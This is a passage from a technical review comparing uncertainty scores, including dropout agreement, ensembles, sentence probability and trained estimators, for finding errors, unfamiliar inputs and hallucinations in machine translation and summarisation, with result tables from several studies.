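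This result concerns averages, but a user has to judge single sentences. With 500 sentences in each group, a difference can be significant at this level even if a random unfamiliar sentence scores below a random familiar one only 55% of the time. Fomicheva and colleagues did not report how much the two groups overlapped or compare the quality of the translations. The experiment therefore shows that D-TP responds to unfamiliar text, but not that it identifies the bad translations of that text.

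### Other systems and other ways of decoding

In a second experiment, Fomicheva and colleagues translated 400 of the Estonian test sentences with several variants of the system and collected human ratings for each variant. One variant replaced the Transformer, the standard design, with an older recurrent network. Another was an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of four Transformers that had started training from different random weights. Two others were meant to produce more varied translations. One used diverse beam search, and the other was a mixture of experts, which has five components that learn to translate differently.

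| Variant | Correlation with ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, beam search | 0.482 | 58.9 |
| Transformer, token sampling | 0.533 | 42.0 |
| Transformer, diverse beam search | 0.424 | 55.1 |
| Recurrent network | 0.502 | 43.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.449 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble of four Transformers | 0.538 | 61.2 |
| Transformer, beam search, scored by D-TP | 0.526 | 58.9 |

All the rows except the last use ordinary sentence probability. The ensemble had the best translations and the highest correlation, and D-TP came close to it without extra training. Fomicheva and colleagues recommend using either one.

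Token sampling lowered the average translation rating by 17 points compared with beam search, but its probabilities correlated more strongly with the ratings. Fomicheva and colleagues take this as a sign that sampling gives better calibrated probabilities. The correlation could also be higher because sampled translations vary more in quality, or because beam search produces a narrower range of scores.

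With a sample of 400, a correlation of about 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the gap of 0.05 between sampling and beam search could easily be chance. D-TP and sentence probability are easier to compare because they score the same translations, but the gain from dropout is only 0.044 here, compared with 0.156 on the full Estonian test set of 1,000 sentences.

Sample size probably does not explain all of that discrepancy. D-TP's correlation fell from 0.642 to 0.526, but choosing 400 of the 1,000 sentences at random would usually shift a correlation of 0.64 by less than 0.05. Sentence probability had almost the same correlation in both tests (0.486 and 0.482). The 400 sentences also had a lower average rating than the full Estonian dataset (58.9 compared with 64.4), so they may have been unusually hard, or the system or the raters may have differed.

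It is unclear which figure is more typical for Estonian. Wang and colleagues recalculated the gain on 1,000 other sentences and got 0.13, close to the larger figure. But the other five language pairs gained only 0.05 to 0.08 in the original test, so around 0.05 seems a safer guess for a new system than 0.15.

### Training for longer

Fomicheva and colleagues also trained the Estonian-English system for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it after each one. They measured translation quality with the automatic metric Meteor because collecting human ratings 60 times would have been impractical. Quality rose and then levelled off, but its correlation with the translations' probabilities declined as training continued.

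The training loss helps explain this. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is −log 0.9, or 0.105. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.010 without changing which token ranks first. Once a network predicts most of the training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. If it also becomes more confident about its mistakes on new sentences, probability becomes a worse guide to quality.

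So two systems can translate equally well while one has much less useful probabilities. Developers who plan to use sentence probability should check its usefulness as well as translation quality to decide when to stop training, since the decline would not show up in quality. Fomicheva and colleagues tracked only the ordinary probabilities in this experiment, so the results don't show whether D-TP would decline too.

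### Dutch sentences in a German-English system

Xiao and colleagues changed the input much more. They trained a German-English system on 4.6 million sentence pairs and then gave it 3,000 Dutch sentences. Dutch shares many words with German, so the input looks plausible to someone who speaks neither language, but the system could not translate it. They compared BLEUVar with the beam score. BLEUVar measures how much the translations from different dropout masks disagree, and the beam score is the log-probability of the ordinary translation, partly corrected for length.

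BLEUVar clearly separated the two languages, but the beam score did not. The table shows average BLEUVar over ten dropout runs, on a scale from 0 to 9,000.

| Words in the output | German input | Dutch input |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,580 | 4,772 |
| 11–20 | 1,867 | 5,388 |
| 21–30 | 1,614 | 5,580 |
| 31–40 | 1,508 | 6,039 |
| 41–50 | 1,503 | 6,706 |
| 51 or more | 2,794 | 7,043 |

Even the shortest Dutch outputs had a much higher average score than the longest German ones, so length does not explain the difference between the two languages. One Dutch sentence about debtor countries scored 8,617. Its dropout translations were different strings of nonsense, with fragments such as "rival" and "bankr" repeated many times.

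Xiao and colleagues then mixed the German and Dutch sentences and discarded the most uncertain half. With BLEUVar, the quality of the remaining half was close to that of the German sentences alone. BLEUVar did far better than the log of the mean probability over the same dropout masks. The result therefore depended on how the dropout runs were combined, probably because one run with a high probability is enough to keep the mean high.

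Xiao and colleagues recognise that a simple language detector could also find the Dutch sentences. They meant the test as an extreme case of unfamiliar input.

#### Small and large training sets

In a less extreme test, Xiao and colleagues used a system trained on 284,000 sentence pairs of news commentary to translate news and proceedings of the European Parliament. BLEUVar ranked the translations much better than the beam score did in both cases, and the beam score was erratic on the parliamentary text. Since BLEUVar was also much better on news, the change of subject cannot be the only reason for its advantage. The small training set probably contributed too.

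Xiao and colleagues trained English-German systems on 50,000, 100,000 and 4.6 million sentence pairs. BLEUVar was clearly better than the beam score with the two small training sets. With 4.6 million pairs, all the dropout scores ranked news translations slightly worse than the beam score did, even with five times as many runs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that even ordinary test sentences are somewhat unfamiliar to a system trained on little data.

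This explains why dropout helps with small training sets, but not why it does slightly worse with large ones. A likely reason is that well-trained masked networks mostly agree on the meaning, so they differ mainly in wording. Xiao and colleagues print five dropout translations of a German sentence meaning that vegan dishes are for everyone. The translations vary between "basically" and "essentially", and between "are for" and "are available for". Four are good English, and the fifth leaves a German word ending in place. Yet BLEUVar was 3,122, higher than the average for German sentences of any length. The beam score avoids this problem because it does not compare wordings, although having several good wordings can lower the probability too.

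The BLEUVar curves may overstate the method's advantage, because the BLEUVar test also replaced the ordinary translation with the dropout translation that agreed best with the others. Some of the higher quality may come from choosing a better translation rather than from ranking the sentences better.

The slight loss on news and the human ratings both fit the view that dropout helps most when the input is unfamiliar. In the human ratings, D-TP beat sentence probability on all six language pairs, including two with more than 22 million sentence pairs of training data. Those tests used Wikipedia sentences, and for those two pairs Fomicheva and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that shared few words with the training data. Their test sentences were therefore less familiar to the systems than news was to a system trained partly on news. The two studies also used different scores and different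 measures of quality.

### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs

A score that detects bad outputs well may detect unfamiliar inputs poorly, or the reverse. Malinin and Gales tested both kinds of detection, using ensembles instead of dropout. They trained ten networks each for English-German and English-French translation, and six for speech recognition.

#### Errors

To test how well each score finds errors, Malinin and Gales gradually replaced outputs with correct references, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly the average quality rose. They summarised the result as a prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The first score in the table is the negative average log-probability per token under the ensemble. Reverse mutual information estimates knowledge uncertainty by measuring disagreement between the networks.

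| Test set | Log-probability of the output | Entropy | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German news | 0.458 | 0.281 | 0.289 |
| English-French news | 0.390 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Audiobooks, clear speech | 0.659 | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| Audiobooks, harder speech | 0.717 | 0.688 | 0.648 |
| Meetings | 0.668 | 0.572 | 0.635 |

The ensemble's log-probability did best on every test set. Malinin and Gales explain that entropy also depends on tokens the program did not choose, which are irrelevant to whether the chosen ones are right. This matters more in translation, where there are more acceptable alternatives. Length correction also helped, raising the PRR of the log-probability score from 0.307 to 0.466 in a related test on English-German.

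The figures are higher for speech recognition partly because quality is easier to measure there. A recording has one correct transcript, so counting wrong words works well. Translation quality was measured with BLEU, which can give a good translation a low score merely because its wording differs from the reference. The translation figures may therefore understate how well the reliability scores find real errors.

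#### Unfamiliar inputs

The scores ranked differently when Malinin and Gales tested how well they separated unfamiliar inputs from ordinary English news. The next table gives the AUROC for the English-German ensemble. A value below 0.5 means the score tended to indicate more certainty on the unfamiliar inputs than on the news.

| Unfamiliar input | Log-probability | Reverse mutual information | BLEUVar |
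|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook transcripts | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.651 |
| English with the words shuffled | 0.827 | 0.965 | 0.808 |
| French | 0.217 | 0.796 | 0.468 |
| German | 0.349 | 0.892 | 0.361 |

Reverse mutual information did best on all four, by a wide margin on the shuffled and foreign text. Even the variance of the log-probability across the networks, the ensemble version of D-Var, reached 0.71 on French and 0.93 on shuffled English. D-Var had been one of the worst dropout scores at predicting human ratings. Variance evidently helps detect unfamiliar input but is much less useful for judging whether a particular translation is good.

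Log-probability failed on French and German because the networks copied the foreign words into the output with high confidence. Malinin and Gales confirmed this cause by giving the ensemble German sentences and having it score fixed texts instead of its own outputs. Log-probability detected the unfamiliar pairs almost perfectly when the text was the correct English translation (AUROC 0.989), but the AUROC fell to 0.113 when the text was a copy of the German sentence.

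Copying also explains why BLEUVar scored below 0.5 here after separating Dutch from German so well. If every network copies the input, their outputs are the same and BLEUVar is low. In the Dutch example that Xiao and colleagues print, the system produced broken English instead of a copy, and the wording differed between runs. So whether comparing texts reveals foreign input depends on how the system fails. Reverse mutual information was more robust because it uses the networks' probabilities, which can differ even when the texts match, but its AUROC was only 0.678 on German input to the English-French system.

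In speech recognition, total and knowledge uncertainty did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar recordings. For meeting recordings, the AUROC was 0.979 for log-probability (total uncertainty) and 0.974 for reverse mutual information (knowledge uncertainty). Transcription involves little aleatoric uncertainty that could obscure knowledge uncertainty.

Using several candidate outputs also affected the two tasks differently. With five translations per sentence instead of one, the AUROC of reverse mutual information on French input rose from 0.709 to 0.796. For finding errors, extra candidates made little difference or reduced performance, because the score then depended less on the output being judged. Scoring only the translation in question is therefore better for judging its quality, but several translations can reveal more about whether the system understands the input.

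These experiments did not test dropout directly, and ten separately trained networks may differ more than ten masked versions of one network. But Malinin and Gales also built an ensemble from the last ten epochs of a single training run. Its AUROC was 0.732 on French and 0.947 on shuffled English, only moderately below the full ensemble's.

### Disagreement between summaries

Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Should We Trust This Summary?*, generated up to 20 summaries of each text with dropout on, using the summarisation models BART and PEGASUS. They measured disagreement with BLEUVar, averaged over pairs of summaries. They then discarded the texts with the most disagreement and checked how much the quality of the remaining summaries improved, as measured by ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary.

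| Model and texts | Gain in ROUGE-1 after discarding 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, BBC articles | 8.0% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| BART, BBC articles | 6.5% | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| PEGASUS, CNN and Daily Mail articles | 4.6% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| BART, CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.2% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| PEGASUS, email subject lines | 18.7% | 36.0% | 58.4% |

Quality rose steadily in every case. The gains were smallest for CNN and Daily Mail. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas attribute this to those summaries taking more of their wording directly from the articles.

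However, a text with many possible good summaries tends to have high disagreement and low ROUGE, even if every generated summary is good. Some of the improvement may therefore come from discarding texts with many acceptable summaries rather than texts that were summarized badly. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas also did not compare BLEUVar with sentence probability. Their results show that dropout disagreement is informative for summaries, but not that it justifies the computation needed to generate 20 summaries per text.

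An example from Gidiotis and Tsoumakas shows that dropout summaries can largely agree even when some of them get a fact wrong. A BBC article reported that the football club Torquay United had signed two players, one of them Myles Anderson. Nine of the ten dropout summaries mentioned an Anderson, of which three called him Myles, three Lewis, and the others Liam, Matt and James. The summaries otherwise overlapped so much that the paper presents this as a case of low uncertainty. Comparing the names alone would have revealed the problem.

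They also tried returning the dropout summary that agreed best with the others, which raised ROUGE-1 by about 0.4 to 0.6 points with 20 runs. The improvement came mainly from uncertain texts. For the most certain 10% to 20%, the new summary was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the ordinary one, so dropout again helped little on familiar inputs.

### Cheaper detectors and ordinary changes of subject

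If the main strength of dropout is detecting unfamiliar inputs, it should be compared with methods designed for that purpose. Density-based methods record the network's internal representations of training examples and flag a new input if its representation falls where few of them lie. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average training example adjusted for how much the examples vary in each direction. For a single feature that averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.

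In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) tested density-based methods with two pre-trained models, T5 and BART, on translation, summarisation and question answering. These methods often detected unfamiliar inputs better than ensembles did, with much less computation. They probably compete well with dropout too, since Malinin and Gales cite evidence that separately trained ensembles outperform other kinds, including those made with dropout. But density-based methods require representations of the training data, which users of someone else's model may not have.

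Many of these experiments also changed the input much more than most users would. People rarely give an English translation system shuffled sentences or the wrong language. Fathullah and colleagues tested more natural changes, using ensembles of five networks trained largely on text such as news. One ensemble translated English into German, and a larger one translated English into Russian. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of text from news.

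| Text | German: total uncertainty | German: knowledge uncertainty | Russian: total uncertainty | Russian: knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical articles | 0.480 | 0.619 | 0.393 | 0.532 |
| Reddit posts | 0.645 | 0.637 | 0.708 | 0.690 |
| Specialised Wikipedia articles | 0.301 | 0.440 | 0.510 | 0.603 |

Knowledge uncertainty was better on the medical and Wikipedia texts and slightly worse on Reddit. But no score exceeded 0.71, while reverse mutual information had reached 0.965 on shuffled English. For German, both kinds of uncertainty did worse than guessing on the Wikipedia texts.

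Sentence length may explain part of this failure. Fathullah and colleagues found that the networks' uncertainty fell as they generated more of a translation, so long sentences had lower average uncertainty. If the unfamiliar texts have longer sentences than the news, they can look more familiar. Training a single network to imitate the ensemble largely removed the link between length and uncertainty. For German, this network's knowledge uncertainty reached 0.731 on medical articles but only 0.488 on Wikipedia.

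All these results come from pre-2024 translation systems and summarisers. Large language models train on a much wider range of text, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar to them. Most can translate Dutch, for example, so repeating the Dutch experiment on one would no longer test unfamiliar input.

An unfamiliar text may also be easy to translate. *RainProof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2023) found that detectors of unfamiliar inputs can discard texts that a model handles well and keep texts that it handles badly. A low AUROC on Wikipedia articles is therefore harmless if the translations are good. A high AUROC on medical articles is of little use unless the score also identifies the wrong translations. A better test would use ordinary text from outside the training domain and have people rate the translations. The Wikipedia ratings that Fomicheva and colleagues collected come closest to this,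 and D-TP did better than sentence probability on them.

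## Tests on translations that people marked as hallucinations

A translation unrelated to its source is much worse than a clumsy one, but such translations are so rare that a score can miss them and still correlate well with human ratings. Earlier researchers often induced hallucinations, for example by misspelling the source, and identified them with automatic rules. Guerreiro and colleagues instead asked professional translators to mark the hallucinations that a system had produced from clean, familiar text.

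### The German-English corpus

The researchers trained a standard Transformer with 77 million parameters on two thirds of a set of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs. After discarding badly matched pairs from the remaining third, they had about 1.3 million sentences to translate. These were too many to check by hand, so they used ten detection methods to pick out possible hallucinations. For each method, they took about 250 of the lowest-scoring translations, then sampled more from the worst 0.4% as ranked by that method.

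This gave 3,415 translations. The translators judged 2,048 of them correct, found less serious errors in 1,073, and marked 294 as hallucinations, which fall into three types.

| Type | Meaning of the German | System's output | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory: repeats words or phrases | If the rules make compromise impossible, this is called aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." | 86 |
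| Strongly detached: mostly unrelated to the source | In Stockholm above all, bus and underground fares cost too much | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." | 90 |
| Fully detached: unrelated to the source | Move into the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply, marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." | 118 |

Wrong names, wrong dates and omissions count as lesser errors here, because the output is still based on the source. The corpus therefore tests whether a score detects output detached from the source, but some other errors could do just as much harm.

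Two translators both judged 400 of the translations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment. Some of a detector's apparent mistakes on strongly detached translations may therefore be cases on which people also disagree.

### Which scores found the hallucinations

Guerreiro and colleagues compared the methods by having each flag the 0.4% of the 1.3 million translations that it scored worst. Sentence probability found more hallucinations than any other method that works without a reference translation, and did about as well as COMET, a trained metric that uses one. MC-DSim, which compares ten dropout translations with the original output, found a good share of the hallucinations, but fewer than sentence probability did. Sentence probability also flagged most of the ones MC-DSim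 found. A simple rule that looks for repeated phrases found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations, but raised no false alarms.

COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, was surprisingly poor at detecting hallucinations, though it was then among the best of the trained estimators of translation quality. It found lesser errors about as well as COMET did, but it found fewer than half as many hallucinations and missed almost all the fully detached ones. Keeping only the sentence-probability flags that COMET-QE confirmed would have discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that sentence probability had caught. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that estimators like COMET-QE have little basis for ranking the worst outputs because the rated translations used to train them include few terrible ones.

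#### Source contribution and similarity across languages

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested more detectors on the same corpus in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. They count 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors, so 29 translations have moved from lesser errors to hallucinations.

One of their detectors, ALTI, measures how much the source contributed to the output. It splits each network layer's output into parts that come from the source and parts that come from the tokens already written. It then calculates the source's share in each prediction. A low average share suggests that the system was mostly continuing its own text. Like dropout, ALTI requires access to the network's internals.

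The other detectors use separate models. LaBSE, trained to pick out a sentence's true translation from among wrong ones, turns sentences in many languages into vectors. The score is the similarity between the vectors of the source and the translation. XNLI uses a language-inference model to estimate the probability that the source implies the translation and the probability that the translation implies the source, then multiplies the two.

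The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is guessing.

| Score | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, all | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| ALTI | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
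| COMET, with a reference | 83.4 | 87.7 | 19.2 | 12.6 |

ALTI is barely better than sentence probability at detecting hallucinations in general, but it has more than twice the precision on fully detached ones. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because ALTI averages over all tokens, so it works best when nearly every token is unrelated to the source. LaBSE is much better than sentence probability on both groups. It requires a second network trained on both languages, but no access to the translation system.

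#### What a precision of 13.9% means

A user relying on sentence probability would have to flag about 2,090 of the 3,415 translations (61%) to catch 90% of the 323 hallucinations, and only one in seven of the flagged translations would be a hallucination. With LaBSE, the user would flag about 1,120 translations to catch the same share, and one in four would be a hallucination. If the user flagged translations at random, 9.5% of them would be hallucinations.

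The flags are less wasteful for someone who wants to catch every kind of error, because about a third of the other translations in the corpus contain lesser errors. Precision would also differ on ordinary text. Hallucinations are much rarer there, which would lower precision, but most good translations score better than the suspect ones in this corpus, which would raise it. On this corpus, an AUROC of 83 is too low for a user who must catch nearly every hallucination and can check only a few translations.

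#### Differences between types

Most of the difficulty in detection comes from hallucinations that are not fully detached. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) computed the AUROC separately for each type of hallucination. They also tested CometKiwi, a newer trained estimator.

| Score | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | All |
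|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 | 83.4 |
| LaBSE | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 | 91.7 |
| CometKiwi | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 | 87.0 |

Sentence probability is least effective at detecting oscillation, probably because a phrase becomes easy to predict once the system starts repeating it. The repeated tokens then raise the sentence's average token probability.

CometKiwi does better than sentence probability overall, so not all trained estimators fail as COMET-QE does. CometKiwi was trained on more than a million human ratings, including ratings of hallucinations and other very poor translations. This fits the explanation that COMET-QE failed because its training data had too few such translations.

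### Replacing flagged translations

Dropout was useful for repairing translations, although dropout agreement was not the best detector. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 random translations that sentence probability had flagged, generated ten new translations for each with dropout on, and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. In human annotation, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by two thirds. Almost all the translations that had been correct stayed correct.

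For example, the system had translated a sentence about a camper van as praise for friendly staff and a clean room. The replacement correctly described a two-person van with a shower, a toilet and enough room for both travellers.

COMET-QE did very badly as a detector, but it worked well for selecting replacements, and better than sentence probability did. Selection is easier for it because it only has to score a good translation above others of the same sentence, not separate hallucinations from thousands of lesser errors.

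Dale and colleagues repeated the repair on 200 translations, of which 55% were hallucinations and 20% were correct. The share of correct translations rose to 54% when COMET-QE chose the replacement, 56% with LaBSE and 49% with ALTI. These shares are well below 85%, but this sample started with many more hallucinations. Hallucinations still made up 22% of outputs after repair with COMET-QE and 16% with LaBSE.

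They also checked whether dropout was a good way to generate the alternatives by comparing it, on automatic metrics, with ordinary beam search, token sampling, and versions of beam search designed to produce varied outputs. Beam search with dropout did best whichever score was used to choose the replacement, and quality was still rising beyond ten alternatives.

These results show that most hallucinations are unstable. The system can usually translate the sentence, and a small random change to the network often makes it do so. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" in generation rather than a deep defect in the model.

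Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, and they seem to come from the training data. Only four of the 44 different texts of this type in the corpus are exact copies of training sentences, but the texts contain long strings of words that are frequent in the training data. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, found the sentence about friendly staff 104 times among 380 examples they took from the corpus. That count is hard to reconcile with 44 different texts among 118 translations, which would allow at most 75 copies of one sentence. Either way, the results for fully detached hallucinations may depend heavily on a few stock phrases.

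### Why dropout agreement did worse here

Dropout did not beat sentence probability here, even though D-TP beat it on the human ratings. There are several possible reasons, and we can distinguish only some of them with this corpus.

**The dropout scores differ.** D-TP rescores one fixed translation, whereas MC-DSim and D-Lex-Sim compare texts. D-Lex-Sim performed less consistently on the ratings than D-TP, and it did worse than sentence probability on English-German in both sets of results. MC-DSim's loss on German-English therefore does not sharply contradict the ratings results. Guerreiro and colleagues did not test D-TP, but they released the system and its translations, so others can compute D-TP on the same outputs to find out whether the problem is dropout itself or the comparison of texts.

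**The text was familiar to the system.** It was trained on almost four million sentence pairs from the same collection as the test sentences. When Xiao and colleagues tested a system trained on a similar amount of data, dropout scores did not help on news. The result here is consistent with that, but this corpus covers only one system and one language pair, so it cannot show whether familiarity was the cause.

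Hallucinations are rare and extreme errors, and a score that ranks ordinary translations well may be poor at finding them. COMET-QE is an example. However, MC-DSim did much better on hallucinations than on lesser errors, so there is no sign that dropout agreement is particularly weak on extreme errors.

**The corpus only contains hallucinations that at least one of the ten detection methods flagged.** Sentence probability and MC-DSim each contributed suspects by the same procedure, so the selection did not directly favour either. But sentence probability also flagged nearly all the hallucinations found by another method, which looks for source words that receive little attention. Including that method may therefore have added hallucinations of the kind that sentence probability catches. A random sample would avoid this problem, but if 0.2% of translations were hallucinations, which is the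 low end of the rates in earlier studies, people would have to read about 150,000 translations to find 300 hallucinations.

**Some hallucinations may be stable but improbable.** A system with no good translation for a sentence may spread its probability thinly over many outputs. A stock phrase could still be the top output under every dropout mask. The runs would then agree, but the phrase would have a low probability in all of them. This would fit the findings that fully detached hallucinations are difficult to repair and that sentence probability has a high AUROC on them. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare MC-DSim and sentence probability on the stock phrases alone.

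The first two explanations seem most likely, because both match results from other studies. Neither gives a reason to expect MC-DSim, which takes much more computation, to beat sentence probability on well-resourced, familiar text.

### Unfamiliar text

The success of sentence probability did not carry over to text unlike the training data. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) trained a German-English system mainly on news and tested it on European Union legislation. They also trained an English-Chinese system and tested it on TED talk transcripts. Bilingual annotators marked 189 of 423 German-English outputs and 111 of 408 English-Chinese outputs as detached hallucinations. The table shows AUROC as a percentage.

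| Detector | German-English, legislation | English-Chinese, talks |
|---|---|---|
| Model probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors (LASER) | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| Classifier using source-contribution patterns | 91.4 | 96.5 |

Probability was no better than guessing on the talks and worse than guessing on the legislation. Xu and colleagues found that probability could be low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common words, and legislation has many terms that are rare in news. If their score was not corrected for length, sentence length would also have distorted the ranking. But the result also fits the Estonian-English experiment by Fomicheva and colleagues, where D-TP responded to unfamiliar text but sentence probability did not. Dropout might therefore have done better than probability here, but Xu and colleagues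 did not test it.

COMET-QE did far better on Xu and colleagues' corpus than on the earlier one from Guerreiro and colleagues. Sample selection probably explains part of the difference. Guerreiro and colleagues included the translations that COMET-QE had rated worst, and most of these had errors but were not hallucinations, so they count as false positives when COMET-QE is used to detect hallucinations. Xu and colleagues chose their suspected hallucinations with other metrics. But selection can't explain the whole difference, because COMET-QE also missed the fully detached hallucinations that other methods had found in the earlier corpus.

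The best detector in these tests was a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters that uses the contribution of each source word. When the systems hallucinated, they tended to rely on a few source words, often near the beginning of the sentence, and on the same ones at each step. In the artificial hallucinations that Xu and colleagues used to find these patterns, the total contribution of the source was slightly higher than normal. This conflicts with the idea behind ALTI, that a low total is the warning sign. The two studies used different measures of contribution and different kinds of hallucinations, so both findings may hold in their own settings.

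Xu and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, with 10,000 English news sentences in which hallucinations were rare. Of the 20 translations that the classifier ranked as most suspect, 45% were hallucinations. Requiring two detectors to agree raised precision to between 83% and 89% but found at most about a dozen hallucinations.

### Eighteen translation directions

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to 18 translation directions, using a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, a system that translates between about 200 languages. The directions pair English with five well-resourced languages and with Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, and pair Spanish with Yoruba. *OTTAWA* (2024), which used the *HalOmi* corpus to test a detector based on word alignment, reports that the corpus contains 2,865 examples.

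Annotators graded each hallucination as small, partial or full. The measure was how often each score correctly ordered two translations with different grades, so guessing would again give 0.5. The averages over all directions were as follows.

| Score | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| ALTI | 0.74 | 0.48 |
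| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Attention compared with good translations | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Sentence probability was the most consistent of the earlier detectors on hallucinations, but it was barely better than guessing on omissions. Leaving something out doesn't necessarily make the remaining words improbable. A variant of ALTI that measures how much the system used each source word did best on omissions, with a score of 0.77.

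The ranking of detection methods from the German-English corpus mostly did not hold. LaBSE lost its large lead, and XNLI fell close to chance on the languages with little training data. The attention-based method, which had reached an AUROC of 87 on German-English, was also close to chance. *HalOmi* attributes these changes to the earlier reliance on a single language pair.

Sample selection may be another reason. The German-English sample was chosen partly by sentence probability, so it included many correct translations with misleadingly low scores. LaBSE was not used in the selection, so its false alarms were less well represented. For *HalOmi*, both scores were used to choose the sample, and they performed about equally well. The best detector overall was BLASER-QE, a network trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning, which was not used in the selection. The attention-based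 method was not used either, and it did not do well. Still, when only one of two detectors was used to choose the sample, small differences between them are hard to interpret.

Individual examples show how sentence probability can mislead. The system correctly translated the one-word sentence "Kemet." as "Kemet.", but the translation scored −2.76, far worse than most of the hallucinations printed alongside it did. Short texts with rare words are improbable even when they are right. A Spanish translation scored −0.39, better than a fully correct translation at −0.74, although annotators marked a few added words in it as a hallucination. Those words only expanded the title "Speaker of the House" to mention the House of Representatives.

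The rating studies and the work of Xiao and colleagues suggest that dropout agreement might do better on languages with little training data. *HalOmi* would have been a good place to test this, but it included no dropout scores, so the question is still open for hallucinations.

### Translations by large language models

Later systems hallucinate in different ways. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) compared the March 2023 version of ChatGPT with M2M, a family of dedicated translation systems. When they introduced small errors such as misspellings into the source, ChatGPT sometimes wrote in the wrong language, added material or failed to translate. It did not produce the endless repetitions common in M2M's output. Sampling again from ChatGPT fixed the vast majority of its hallucinations, which suggests that they too were unstable.

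M2M's detached hallucinations on ordinary text were harder to fix. Switching to NLLB or ChatGPT worked better than switching to another M2M model, which often failed. The researchers attribute these failures to the M2M models' shared training data. Masked versions of one network also share their training data, which is another reason to expect some hallucinations to persist under dropout.

Recent work on language models mostly uses separate detectors. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) finds a model's hallucinated translations with BLASER-QE, then uses them as examples of what the model should avoid. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) asks language models to pick which of two translations contains a hallucination.

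Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation company Language Weaver, describe additions that are much subtler than the sentence about friendly staff. In one Dutch translation, a model changed "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" to North Korea's program, although the source sentence did not name a country. They found that LaBSE could not reliably detect such short additions, because the rest of the translation was very similar to the source.

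They then tried flagging two or more consecutive words in the translation that matched nothing in the source. On 197 English-Italian translations, this caught 17 of 22 unsupported additions but raised 59 false alarms. Their own trained quality estimator raised no false alarms but caught only four of the additions. A few of the false alarms were helpful expansions, and in other texts models had usefully written out "NSW" as "New South Wales".

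Vasileva and Sim did not test sentence probability or dropout agreement, but both signals would probably be poor at detecting such additions. One improbable word barely lowers the average over a long translation, and dropout translations that differ by one word overlap almost completely. Sentence probability did well on detached hallucinations, but that result is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect the additions that language models now make.

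## Sampling tokens in place of dropout in large language models

Fomicheva and colleagues trained their translation systems with dropout, so they only had to leave it on to compute their scores. Developers pretrain most large language models without dropout, and studies of these models usually measure agreement between outputs produced by sampling tokens. This agreement responds to a different kind of uncertainty than dropout agreement does, though papers often treat the two as the same kind of score.

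### Pretraining without dropout

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes a steady decline in dropout rates, from 0.5 when dropout first appeared in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The LLaMA paper does not report any dropout.

The main reason is the amount of data. Dropout helps when a network sees the same examples many times and starts to memorise them. Pretraining a large language model usually takes a single pass through a huge collection of text, so there is little overfitting to prevent. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations in *STLM Engineering Report*, using networks with fewer than 100 million parameters. On Simple English Wikipedia, which was small enough to overfit, a constant dropout rate of 0.1 improved perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88. On the much larger OpenWebText, it worsened perplexity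 slightly, from 2.29 to 2.34.

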